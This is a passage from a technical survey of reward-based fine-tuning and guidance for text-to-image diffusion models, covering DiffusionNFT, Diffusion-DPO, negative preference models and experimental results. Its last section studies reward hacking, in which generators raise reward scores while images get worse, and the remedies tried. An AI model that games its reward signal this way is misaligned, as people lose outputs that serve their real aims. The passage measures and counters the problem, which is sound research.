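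If the runs come from the tilted distribution, the average of a_t over all runs that pass through x_t is exactly ∇V_t, so a converged network gives the exact guidance term. This method scores finished images rather than the blurry averages used by the standard gradient method for steering. It also avoids backpropagating through the whole chain to the weights, because step 4 treats each noise level separately. However, it still needs a differentiable reward, and step 3 takes a gradient through many denoising steps.

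### Training with or without classifier-free guidance

Developers also have to decide whether to use classifier-free guidance during reward training. Zheng and colleagues report that it is usually on, although it requires a second prediction at each step, which makes training slower and more complicated.

Fine-tuning a model without guidance and then sampling with guidance can change the effective strength of the reward. Suppose fine-tuning adds ∇V_t/β to the conditional score and leaves the unconditional score unchanged. Guidance at scale γ multiplies the difference between the two scores by γ, so the reward term becomes γ∇V_t/β. At γ = 4.5, a model trained with β = 0.5 then behaves as if β were about 0.11. Because one network produces both scores, fine-tuning may instead shift the unconditional score by the same amount, in which case the reward term keeps its original strength.

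Zheng and colleagues' method, DiffusionNFT, drops guidance altogether. It generates a group of images per prompt and converts each reward to a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It then adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and minimizes

r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the true velocity for the noisy image. The two predictions are v⁺ = v_old + b(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − b(v_θ − v_old), where v_old comes from the model that generated the images. (The paper writes β for b.) Training moves the new model toward good images and away from bad ones. The method doesn't need step probabilities, so any sampler can generate the images.

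Zheng and colleagues prove that the best v_θ moves from v_old in the direction that separates good images from average ones, by an amount proportional to 2/b. This is equivalent to adding (2/b) ∇E[r | x_t], a multiple of the gradient of the average reward, to the score. The exact guidance term uses the value function instead, but the two nearly agree when the reward strength is low. Many small rounds therefore behave like repeated tilting with β = b/2, while one large round can overshoot. For example, when the black-and-white pixel has a predicted value of 0.44, rewarding white with b = 1 raises the prediction to 1.25, which is brighter than white. DiffusionNFT also has no KL penalty to keep the model near the original, so it relies on updating v_old slowly and stopping in time.

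The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium include Flow-GRPO models trained with and without guidance:

| Trained on | Guidance | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | No | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Nothing (base model) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | Yes | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
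| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | No | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 5.15 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | No | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 5.33 | 0.68 |
| Five rewards, DiffusionNFT | No | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

In every column, the last model scores higher without guidance than the base model does with it, and it makes only one prediction per step. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward training can teach a model to do what guidance does, or can replace guidance.

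The models trained only on GenEval provide a cleaner test, because they were not trained on the scores in the other columns. DiffusionNFT recovered about half of guidance's benefit for text accuracy, three quarters for PickScore and nearly nine tenths for ImageReward. A model can therefore learn much of what guidance provides through reward training, even when the reward only checks objects. But the model was still worse than the guided base model on all four of these scores. A model that DiffusionNFT trained only on text accuracy generalized so poorly without guidance that Zheng and colleagues turned guidance back on to measure its other scores.

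The strong results in the last row come from training on more rewards, including GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore. Aesthetic and ImageReward were not used in training, but they also predict human ratings and choices, so a model trained on PickScore and HPSv2.1 should do well on them. The evaluation included no human judges.

The table also shows that Flow-GRPO can work without guidance, reaching 0.97 on GenEval from the same unguided start as DiffusionNFT. This makes DiffusionNFT's claimed speed advantage harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues report that it trains up to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO, and their headline comparison is between about 1,000 iterations for DiffusionNFT and more than 5,000 for Flow-GRPO with guidance. Flow-GRPO took about 4,000 iterations without guidance.

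The method's term for bad images does seem essential, because the reward collapsed almost at once when Zheng and colleagues removed it. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the same loss to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the denoising path.

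## Learning from preference pairs directly

The methods in the previous section learn from human choices in two stages, training first a reward model and then the image generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines these stages by training the generator directly on the preference pairs. DPO began with language models in 2023, and Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to images later that year as Diffusion-DPO, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*.

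### Getting rid of the reward model

The derivation starts from the tilted target p*(x | c), solved for the reward:

r(x, c) = β log [p*(x | c) / p(x | c)] + β log Z(c)

The normalizing constant Z(c) is intractable, but it is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Write x_w for the chosen image, x_l for the rejected one, and σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Then

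P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ(β log [p*(x_w | c) / p(x_w | c)] − β log [p*(x_l | c) / p(x_l | c)])

DPO replaces p* with the model being trained, p_θ, and minimizes −log P over the preference pairs. For example, suppose training has made the chosen image twice as likely as under the base model and the rejected image half as likely. At β = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.69, so P is 67 percent.

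### From likelihoods to denoising errors

Language models can compute these probabilities exactly, but diffusion models can't, because many denoising paths lead to the same image. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, summarize how Diffusion-DPO gets around this:

1. Compare the probabilities of whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps.
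2. Move the average over steps outside −log σ. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the result is never smaller than the original loss. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound.
3. Add noise to the two finished images to get x_t, because sampling the denoising paths that lead to a given image is intractable.
4. Replace the log-probability of each step with a squared denoising error.

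(A related method, D3PO, gets its noisy images from the model's own denoising runs instead, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).)

Let e be the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² of the new model and e_base the same error for the base model. The loss for one pair at one noise level is

−log σ(k [(e_base − e) for the chosen image − (e_base − e) for the rejected image])

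where k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The new model should improve on the base model's denoising more for the chosen image than for the rejected one.

Here are two invented outcomes with k = 50:

| | Chosen: base error | Chosen: new error | Rejected: base error | Rejected: new error | P | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.31 |
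| Outcome 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% | 0.20 |

In outcome 1, the error falls by 0.03 for the chosen image and by 0.01 for the rejected one, so the term in brackets is 0.02. The two models are identical at the start of training, so P is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69.

Outcome 2 has a lower loss, even though the new model has become worse at denoising both images. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, and the error rose more on the rejected image. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that this also happens in practice. As Diffusion-DPO training continues, the error on the chosen images keeps rising and the model drifts toward oversaturated or distorted images.

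### The implicit reward

After training, β log [p_θ(x | c) / p(x | c)] acts as a reward. It is called implicit because no network outputs it, whereas a separately trained reward model outputs its reward directly.

A reward model scores an image in one pass and works with any generator. DPO's implicit reward is defined by a specific pair of generators, and estimating it for one image requires running both at many noise levels. Developers can also test a reward model on held-out choices before they use it, but they can check DPO's implicit reward only after training has changed the generator.

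The pairs also leave the implicit reward undetermined for images unlike those that people judged. Suppose the base model makes three kinds of image, and people have compared only A with B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Possible result 1 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Possible result 2 | 20% | 5% | 75% |

At β = 1, both results give an 80 percent probability that people prefer A to B, so their DPO loss is identical. But most of the output in result 2 is C, a kind of image that nobody judged. A separate reward model would also have to score C without human judgments, but its developers could check that score and collect more comparisons if it seemed wrong.

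The two rewards otherwise share their main assumptions. Both rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO also fits a single scale to people with different tastes.

### How well it worked on Stable Diffusion XL

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. Without ties, which make up about 12 percent of the comparisons, the dataset has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *ToPO* (2026). People preferred the fine-tuned model to the original SDXL about 70 percent of the time on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts that test composition and meaning, and about 65 percent on the HPSv2 prompts.

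That was a strong result for 2023, and later automatic scores are consistent with it. Jiang and colleagues tested the released model with six metrics on two sets of prompts, and it beat SDXL in 65.2 percent of comparisons on average.

Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion-NPO* that DPO often does worse than reinforcement learning, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The DanceGRPO comparison in the previous section seems to support this, since DPO barely raised the HPSv2.1 score. But the reward-based methods in that comparison had trained on HPSv2.1, and DPO had not.

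SPO offers a closer comparison. It keeps the DPO loss but generates new images during training and has a reward model pick the winners. Jiang and colleagues measured how often each fine-tuned model beat its own base model:

| Base model | Method | Average of all metrics | HPSv3 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 67.9% | 61.6% |
| SDXL | SPO | 76.9% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
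| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 66.3% | 55.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SPO | 61.0% | 64.9% | 38.7% |

(The last two columns are for Pick-a-Pic's test prompts only.)

On SDXL, SPO easily wins on average score, but its images match their prompts less well than the untrained model's, at least by CLIP score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO loses even on average score. The scores therefore don't show whether a live reward produces pictures that people like more. Developers of recent large models have nonetheless adopted live rewards, with Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image both using the Flow-GRPO update, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

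### Old pairs

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of image pairs, and older generators made most of the images in the popular datasets. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic's images greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse, probably because SDXL already produced better images than the ones it was learning to copy.

DPO is less vulnerable to this because it learns from the difference between two images. If both are mediocre but one has better hands, the model can still learn about hands from the pair. *Linear-DPO* (2026), a variant, reports clear gains even though many of its training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. It also improved the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, mainly in aesthetic quality, since that model already made few structural errors.

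Another remedy is to train on newer data. Jiang and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on HPSv3's pairs, which include images from later generators. The HPSv3 score rose from 7.08 to 8.26 with the full dataset and to 8.03 with a smaller, high-quality subset, so having more pairs helped more here than keeping only the good ones. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) aligns the model to real data instead of preference labels.

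None of this provides human feedback on the model's current images. If training introduces a new defect, an old dataset will have no pairs in which people rejected it. SPO and the methods in the previous section do score new images, but only with a reward model, which may also miss the defect.

### Noisy likelihoods

Likelihood estimates from denoising errors are noisy because the errors depend on the randomly sampled noise and noise level. Averaging over many training pairs doesn't remove the problem, because −log σ is curved.

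Suppose the true value inside σ is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. If the estimate is 4 half the time and −2 the other half, its average is still 1, but the average loss is 1.07. The noise more than triples the loss and also distorts the gradient. Step 2 of the Diffusion-DPO derivation in effect allows this bias, because it averages over noise levels after applying −log σ.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, studied the problem in LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The random quantities there are how much of the text to mask and which tokens. Zhu and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of the estimated preference score (the value inside σ) limits the bias in the loss, and they reduce it in three ways:

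- They average over eight random maskings of each text instead of one.
- They use a different masking level for each of the eight, instead of several maskings at one level.
- They give the new model and the base model the same masked texts, so that much of the noise cancels when they subtract one estimate from the other.

They measured the effect of each change:

| Maskings per text | Masking levels | Same masks for both models | Variance of the score | GSM8K (math) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
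|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 14.3 |

Sharing the masks reduces the variance about a thousandfold without extra computation. Diffusion-DPO already does the equivalent, because its loss uses the same noisy image for both models.

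Removing shared masks affects the benchmark scores much less than the variance. The math score drops by less than a point, and the chat score is the best in the table. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. The proof holds for the loss, but making the loss less noisy doesn't reliably improve the model.

Before preference training, LLaDA scored 78.6 on GSM8K and 10.0 on Arena-Hard. Most of the improvement in math therefore came from using more maskings, while a single masking produced most of the improvement in chat. Preference training with eight maskings takes about eight times as much compute as with one, but still under 0.5 percent of the compute used for pretraining. The 350,000 training pairs weren't purely human choices, because Zhu and colleagues used a reward model to select good data and replaced some responses with the output of stronger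 language models.

### Training a model on what people rejected

Preference training normally produces one improved model, which then makes both predictions in classifier-free guidance. Wang and colleagues argue that the prediction without the prompt, which guidance moves away from, should instead come from a model that makes pictures people dislike.

Their method, Diffusion-NPO (negative preference optimization), trains this second model by swapping the chosen and rejected images in every pair. For methods that use a reward between 0 and 1, it replaces r with 1 − r. The guidance rule becomes

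ε̂ = ε_neg(x_t, t, ∅) + γ (ε_pos(x_t, t, c) − ε_neg(x_t, t, ∅))

where ε_pos comes from the ordinary or preference-trained model and ε_neg from the one trained on reversed pairs.

The two models must not differ too much. If their predictions were independent noise with variance 1, the combination would have a variance of γ² + (γ − 1)², or 98.5 at γ = 7.5. Wang and colleagues therefore give the negative model the weights θ + aη + bδ, where θ is the base weights, η is the change from normal preference training, δ is the change from reversed training, and a and b are between 0 and 1. The negative model then shares part of the positive model's training.

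Their most useful experiment compares Diffusion-NPO with simply training DPO for longer, on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2,000 steps | 21.00 | 27.17 | 0.258 |
| DPO, 4,000 steps | 21.06 | 27.21 | 0.267 |
| DPO, 14,000 steps | 21.19 | 27.37 | 0.398 |
| DPO, 20,000 steps | 21.05 | 27.10 | 0.321 |
| DPO, 2,000 steps, plus reversed training, 2,000 steps | 21.47 | 27.46 | 0.309 |

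With the same 4,000 steps of training, adding a negative model gives higher scores on all three measures than continuing DPO. Longer DPO training reaches a higher ImageReward, but all three scores fall by 20,000 steps, which suggests the model is overfitting its fixed pairs.

The paper's main table shows a larger gain in ImageReward, from 0.11 to 0.31. But its DPO baseline is far below the 0.26 that the same method gets in the table above, so the smaller gain is more believable. On SDXL, adding the negative model to DPO raised PickScore only from 22.57 to 22.69 and ImageReward from 0.877 to 0.921.

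Fifteen volunteers also compared 50 pairs of images each. They tended to prefer Diffusion-NPO's images for fine detail and for color and lighting, and showed a weaker preference for its composition.

Sampling takes no extra passes through the network, because classifier-free guidance already makes two predictions. The method does require extra training and a second set of weights to store and load, though this set is small if training changes only a low-rank addition to the network. Developers of a guidance-distilled model would have to distill the new combination first.

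It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from preferences. Autoguidance, described earlier, improves images by moving away from a worse model, and a model trained on rejected images is also worse. Slightly blurring or otherwise damaging the images used for reversed training improved Diffusion-NPO a little, even though the damage wasn't based on anyone's preferences. A follow-up, *Self-NPO* (2025), trains the negative model on the generator's own unfinished outputs, without preference labels.

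### Turning preference strength up and down

Jiang and colleagues use guidance to adjust the strength of preference training after it has finished. Their preference-guided diffusion combines the base model with a DPO-trained one:

ε̂ = ε_base + w (ε_DPO − ε_base)

At w = 1 this is the DPO model. The difference between the two predictions corresponds to the gradient of the implicit reward, so at each noise level w = 2 has the same effect as halving β. (As with classifier-free guidance, the finished images need not follow the corresponding tilted distribution.)

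A contrastive version trains one copy of the model on chosen images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss. It then adds w times the difference between their predictions to the base model's prediction. This needs only a set of good images and a set of bad ones, not pairs.

On SDXL, the average win rate over the base model was 70.3 percent for preference-guided diffusion and 70.8 percent for the contrastive version, compared with 65.2 percent for plain DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, only the contrastive version clearly beat plain DPO, with 68.8 percent against 63.8 percent, while preference-guided diffusion reached 63.7 percent. Scores rose until w was around 6 and then fell. Running the extra model doubles the sampling time unless developers distill the result into one network.

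Wang and colleagues tried something similar on SDXL and got blurry images. They used the DPO model for the prediction with the prompt and the original model for the prediction without it. Jiang and colleagues trained with a learning rate about 20 times lower than the original Diffusion-DPO's, which probably kept their two models close enough for the difference between their predictions to be useful.

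### When guidance provably helps

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that a distribution of the kind guidance aims at can only do as well as the original or better. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy π̂(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in a situation s. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. They define a new policy

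π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) f(A(s, a))

and prove that its expected total reward is at least that of π̂ if f is bounded, never negative and never decreasing.

The proof first shows that giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage can't lower the average advantage in any situation. It then uses a standard theorem that the total reward doesn't fall if the average advantage is at least zero in every situation. For example, suppose two equally likely actions have advantages of +1 and −1, and f is 0.8 for the better action and 0.2 for the worse one. The new policy picks the better action 80 percent of the time, so the average advantage rises from 0 to 0.6.

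To use guidance, developers label each action in the training data as good or not and train one diffusion model with and without the label. If f is proportional to the probability of the label "good", then at guidance scale w the target distribution is proportional to π̂ f^w. Since f^w is still increasing for every positive w, the guarantee still holds. In the example, w = 3 raises the average advantage to 0.97. Users can therefore choose the strength after training, without retraining for each β.

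The proof assumes that the advantages are correct and that the sampler draws exactly from the new policy. Frans and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and the second is false for ordinary guidance, as Bradley and Nakkiran's examples showed. The theorem also compares each guided policy only with the original, so it doesn't imply that more guidance is better than less.

The experiments point to the same gap between theory and practice. In one set, Frans and colleagues label an action good whenever its advantage is at least zero, which makes f either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the theory predicts that w has no effect. Yet tuning w improved performance, so the benefit must come from something the proof leaves out.

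All the tests used simulated control tasks. In another set of tests, the label was a goal to reach. On one task, moving a cube using camera images, guidance at w = 3 raised the success rate from 13 to 37 percent. With two cubes, the success rate fell from 10 to 7 percent, which is within the variation between runs.

For an image generator, the prompt is the situation and the image is the only action. Suppose the label records whether people chose an image over a random alternative for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of being chosen rises with the reward, so f meets the theorem's conditions and ideal guidance can't lower the average reward. But if a network has learned the label imperfectly, f may rise with something else, such as color saturation, and the guarantee no longer applies to what people want.

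## When a higher reward stops meaning a better image

The case for guiding or training an image model with a reward rests on four premises:

1. The reward ranks images as people do, including the unusual images that strong optimization produces.
2. A model that stays near the base model keeps making images that the reward can judge reliably.
3. An image that gains on one reward has improved overall.
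4. Users don't mind the loss of variety.

All four can fail, and researchers have now measured some of the failures and tried to repair them.

### What counts as over-optimization

Over-optimization, or reward hacking, means that the reward keeps rising while people judge the images to be no better, or even worse. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, calling a reward hackable if a model that maximizes it can end up worse than the base model at what people really want. A training run can pass its best point well before the model gets that bad, so an over-optimized model may still be better than the base model.

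Sampler error and strong classifier-free guidance can both look like reward hacking. In an earlier Gaussian example, approximate guidance overshot the reward's peak even though the reward was exactly what we wanted. A more accurate sampler would fix that, but not a flawed reward. Strong classifier-free guidance reduces variety even without a reward, and turning it off rules it out as the cause. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained without it and still saw reward hacking.

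### Does the reward still rank images as people do?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, put this question to people. They trained FLUX.1-dev to draw the words a prompt asks for, using a reward that measures how accurately a text-recognition (OCR) program reads them back. People then compared images from the original model and three trained ones, and picked a winner on each of three criteria:

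| Model | OCR reward | Text accuracy | Prompt match | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained further | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained models | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

When Flow-GRPO's reward rose from 0.87 to 0.95, people chose its images for quality less than half as often. Despite the higher reward, they usually saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained models. The heavily trained model drew very large letters in unnatural scenes. The two Flow-GRPO models may have split votes, but together they received only 26 percent of the votes for quality, less than the untrained model.

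The OCR program also made the opposite error. It scored one image only 0.50 out of 1 because the lettering was slanted, although the text was correct and people could read it.

GDRO, the method that did best in this comparison, trains on a fixed set of images that the base model made in advance. It adjusts the DPO-style implicit rewards of 16 images per prompt to match their actual rewards, and an extra term keeps the model good at denoising the best image in each group. The model therefore can't learn from strange new images that happen to score well. However, the base model must generate about 314,000 images before training on text can begin.

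Preference rewards can also miss defects in an image. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, in which one image had a visible defect, such as a distorted object, and the other didn't. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, no better than guessing. The LAION aesthetic predictor did so in 42 percent and ImageReward in 68 percent. HPSv2's 83 percent accuracy on ordinary held-out choices evidently doesn't carry over to defects like these.

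Hong and colleagues found such defects with every reward they used in training, although their generator, Janus-Pro, is not a diffusion model. Their remedy, ArtifactReward, scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They automatically tuned the wording of the question on about 200 example images, and the tuned version picked the clean image 80 percent of the time.

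Training on HPS alone raised a model's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetic score from 0.38 to 0.61. Training on both HPS and ArtifactReward raised realism further, to 0.58, but gave a lower aesthetic score of 0.55. On this benchmark, HPS training left defects in the images but didn't make the images worse overall.

Some failures change an image's content or style without making it defective. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a model that added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because images with people received higher rewards. The model also drifted toward an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. PickScore, which was not the training reward, rose with the reward at first and later leveled off or fell.

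### Does staying near the base model help?

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which limits how far fine-tuning moves the model from the original. If the reward ranks images wrongly, for example by favoring oversaturated ones, the penalty limits how much this error affects the model but doesn't correct the ranking.

Liang and colleagues go further and claim that the KL penalty mostly changes how long hacking takes. When their runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, the images showed similar faults, though they judged this by eye and give no measurements. In the earlier Flow-GRPO results, however, the model trained with a penalty did far better on the measure of visible defects than the one trained without it, at the same GenEval score. So a KL penalty can protect quality at equal reward, but it doesn't always do so.

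He and colleagues argue that applying the penalty to every image is wasteful. As the model improves, it moves away from the base model, so the penalty grows and can eventually dominate the training signal. The penalty also discourages good images that the base model rarely makes. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
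|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

(Diversity is the average distance between images for one prompt, measured in the features of a vision network.)

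With the ordinary penalty, HPSv3 and PickScore ended slightly above the base model's scores. But the penalty lowered the GenEval score by 13 points, and the other two scores may have avoided a drop partly because training hadn't progressed as far. When the reward was text accuracy, the penalty lowered the score by 6 points.

GARDO, their own method, changes the penalty in two ways:

- It applies the penalty only to suspicious images, about 10 percent of each batch. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the training reward than on two other scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For example, an image that beats 95 percent of its batch on the training reward but only 30 and 40 percent on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60.
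- It resets the reference model to the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a limit or after a set number of steps.

GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score still ended below the base model's. The evaluation used only automatic scores.

A separate counting test supports the argument about rare images. Models trained on prompts with one to nine objects had to draw ten. The base model got this right 1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 9 percent after training with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.04), 27 percent with a weak one (β = 0.01), 28 percent with no penalty and 38 percent with GARDO. Compared with no penalty, the strong penalty greatly reduced accuracy, while the weak one made little difference.

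GARDO has to run two more scoring networks, and its anchor isn't fixed. Each reset lets the model move a little further, so nothing limits its total distance from the original. The method can also miss faults that the other two scores don't detect. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic predictor gave the higher score to the defective image more often than to the clean one.

He et al. also found a simpler, partial remedy, which is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it magnifies tiny differences in reward. In the run without a KL penalty, this raised the HPSv3 score only from 6.73 to 6.91, so it is no substitute for the other measures.

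### The same failure without training

Over-optimization can also happen while sampling from an unchanged model. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied direct noise optimization (DNO), which adjusts the sampler's noise to raise the reward. When the reward was the aesthetic score and the prompt was "generate an image of a fly", DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness, it produced nearly black images and left out the white cat specified in one prompt. When the reward was a small file size, the image became almost blank.

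DNO already includes a penalty that keeps the noise plausible. Zhai and colleagues show why this isn't enough: a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method, MIRA, tries to limit the change in the output instead. It minimizes

−r(x_0, c) + β(S_0 − S)

where S is the sum over all steps of σ_t² times the squared length of the score (σ_t² here comes from the sampler's noise schedule), and S_0 is the same sum for the original noise. They derive S_0 − S as a stand-in for the KL divergence between the two distributions of images.

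This stand-in for KL divergence is crude. A KL divergence is never negative, but S_0 − S can be, and two very different sampling runs can have the same S. For example, scores of (3, 4) and (5, 0) point in different directions but have the same length. MIRA's near-zero drift by this measure is therefore weak evidence that its images stay close to the base model's, and MIRA also penalizes that same quantity. CMMD, a separate measure of distance from the base model's images, gives better support, at 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

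People also preferred MIRA's images. In a study with 100 participants, they chose MIRA over DNO in 80 percent of comparisons when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the reward. The share was only 56 percent for SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward. On SDXL-Turbo, they chose MIRA over ReNO 63 percent of the time.

MIRA's drawbacks are a lower reward and slow sampling. Each image takes 50 rounds of 100 denoising steps, or 5,000 steps. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as each simpler method, its advantage mostly disappeared for the aesthetic score. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred MIRA to the best of 50 ordinary samples for 53 percent of prompts and to Feynman-Kac steering with 16 particles for 58 percent, but to DAS, another particle method, for only 38 percent. With 45 prompts, none of these results clearly differs from an even split.

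MIRA won at least 73 percent of these timed comparisons when the reward was brightness or darkness. Noise optimization helps most when the base model rarely makes high-reward images.

### Does a gain on one reward carry over?

Training on one reward often lowers others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3 percent, but HPS had fallen 2.8 percent and HP, another preference model, had fallen 4.4 percent.

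Averages can hide how uneven the changes are, so Ba and colleagues also counted the images that improved on every reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and scored its images with four reward models, CLIP, HPS, HP and ICT. After training on HPS alone, 88 percent of images had a higher HPS score than the original model's, but only 8 percent improved on all four scores. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 6 percent would have improved on all four.

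One explanation they give is that the highest reward a good image can reach varies by prompt, while standard training pushes every prompt toward one fixed target. But they write the standard loss as a constant minus the reward, and the constant doesn't affect the gradient. A shared target would matter if the loss measured the distance to it. A simpler problem is that the standard loss keeps falling as the reward rises, so training keeps pushing the reward up no matter how high it already is.

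Their method gives each prompt its own stopping point:

1. Before training, generate 50 images per prompt and score them with all the rewards.
2. Keep every image that no other image beats, where beating means scoring at least as well on every reward and better on one. These images form the prompt's Pareto frontier.
3. During training, match the new images' scores to points on the frontier at the lowest total squared distance, which is called optimal transport, and push them toward those points.
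4. From time to time, ask GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, drop the reward responsible and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Only ICT and HP remained after step 4. The method then searches for better frontiers among the images it generates during training. This improved 17.1 percent of images on all four scores, compared with 13.7 percent for training on HP alone and 13.4 percent for the best weighted sum of the four. But the CLIP score improved for only 44 percent of images, so prompt matching may have suffered.

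Ten annotators compared the results on prompt match and visual appeal. They preferred the new method to the original model 76 percent of the time, to a weighted sum of all four rewards 80 percent of the time, and to training on HP alone 61 percent of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a better reward. The study used 300 prompts, but all the published win rates are multiples of 1/93, so each may come from only 93 comparisons. In that case, the standard error of the 61 percent figure would be about 5 percentage points.

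The extra computation is modest. Building the frontiers took two hours, about 12 percent of the training time, and each training step became 3 percent slower.

Liang and colleagues combined rewards more directly. They first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone, which rewards nothing beyond the requested objects. The model drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough, so they recommend stopping early.

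One method trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from a half-denoised image. Training then compares the outcome with the critic's prediction to assign credit to each denoising step separately. When there are several rewards, the critic predicts each one separately. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave a GenEval score of 0.50, compared with 0.42 when a single prediction covered all the rewards.

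Combining rewards has a price. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score together, all three ended lower than when each was the only reward:

| Reward | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP score | 0.303 | 0.277 |

Combining rewards protects against a fault only if at least one of them detects it. HPS can penalize an empty background that GenEval ignores. But when Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the distorted objects remained because neither reward reliably detected them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds an explicit penalty for hacking behaviors already observed, but the model can still develop new ones.

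The same limit applies to using a held-out reward, one not used in training, to detect over-optimization. In Wang and colleagues' study, a held-out model called UnifiedReward gave Flow-GRPO at 0.87 a slightly higher score for prompt match than it gave GDRO or the untrained model, but people chose Flow-GRPO's images for prompt match less often than those of either other model. UnifiedReward's prompt-match score did fall for the heavily trained model, so it detected the severe over-optimization but not the milder case.

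### Losing meaning and losing variety

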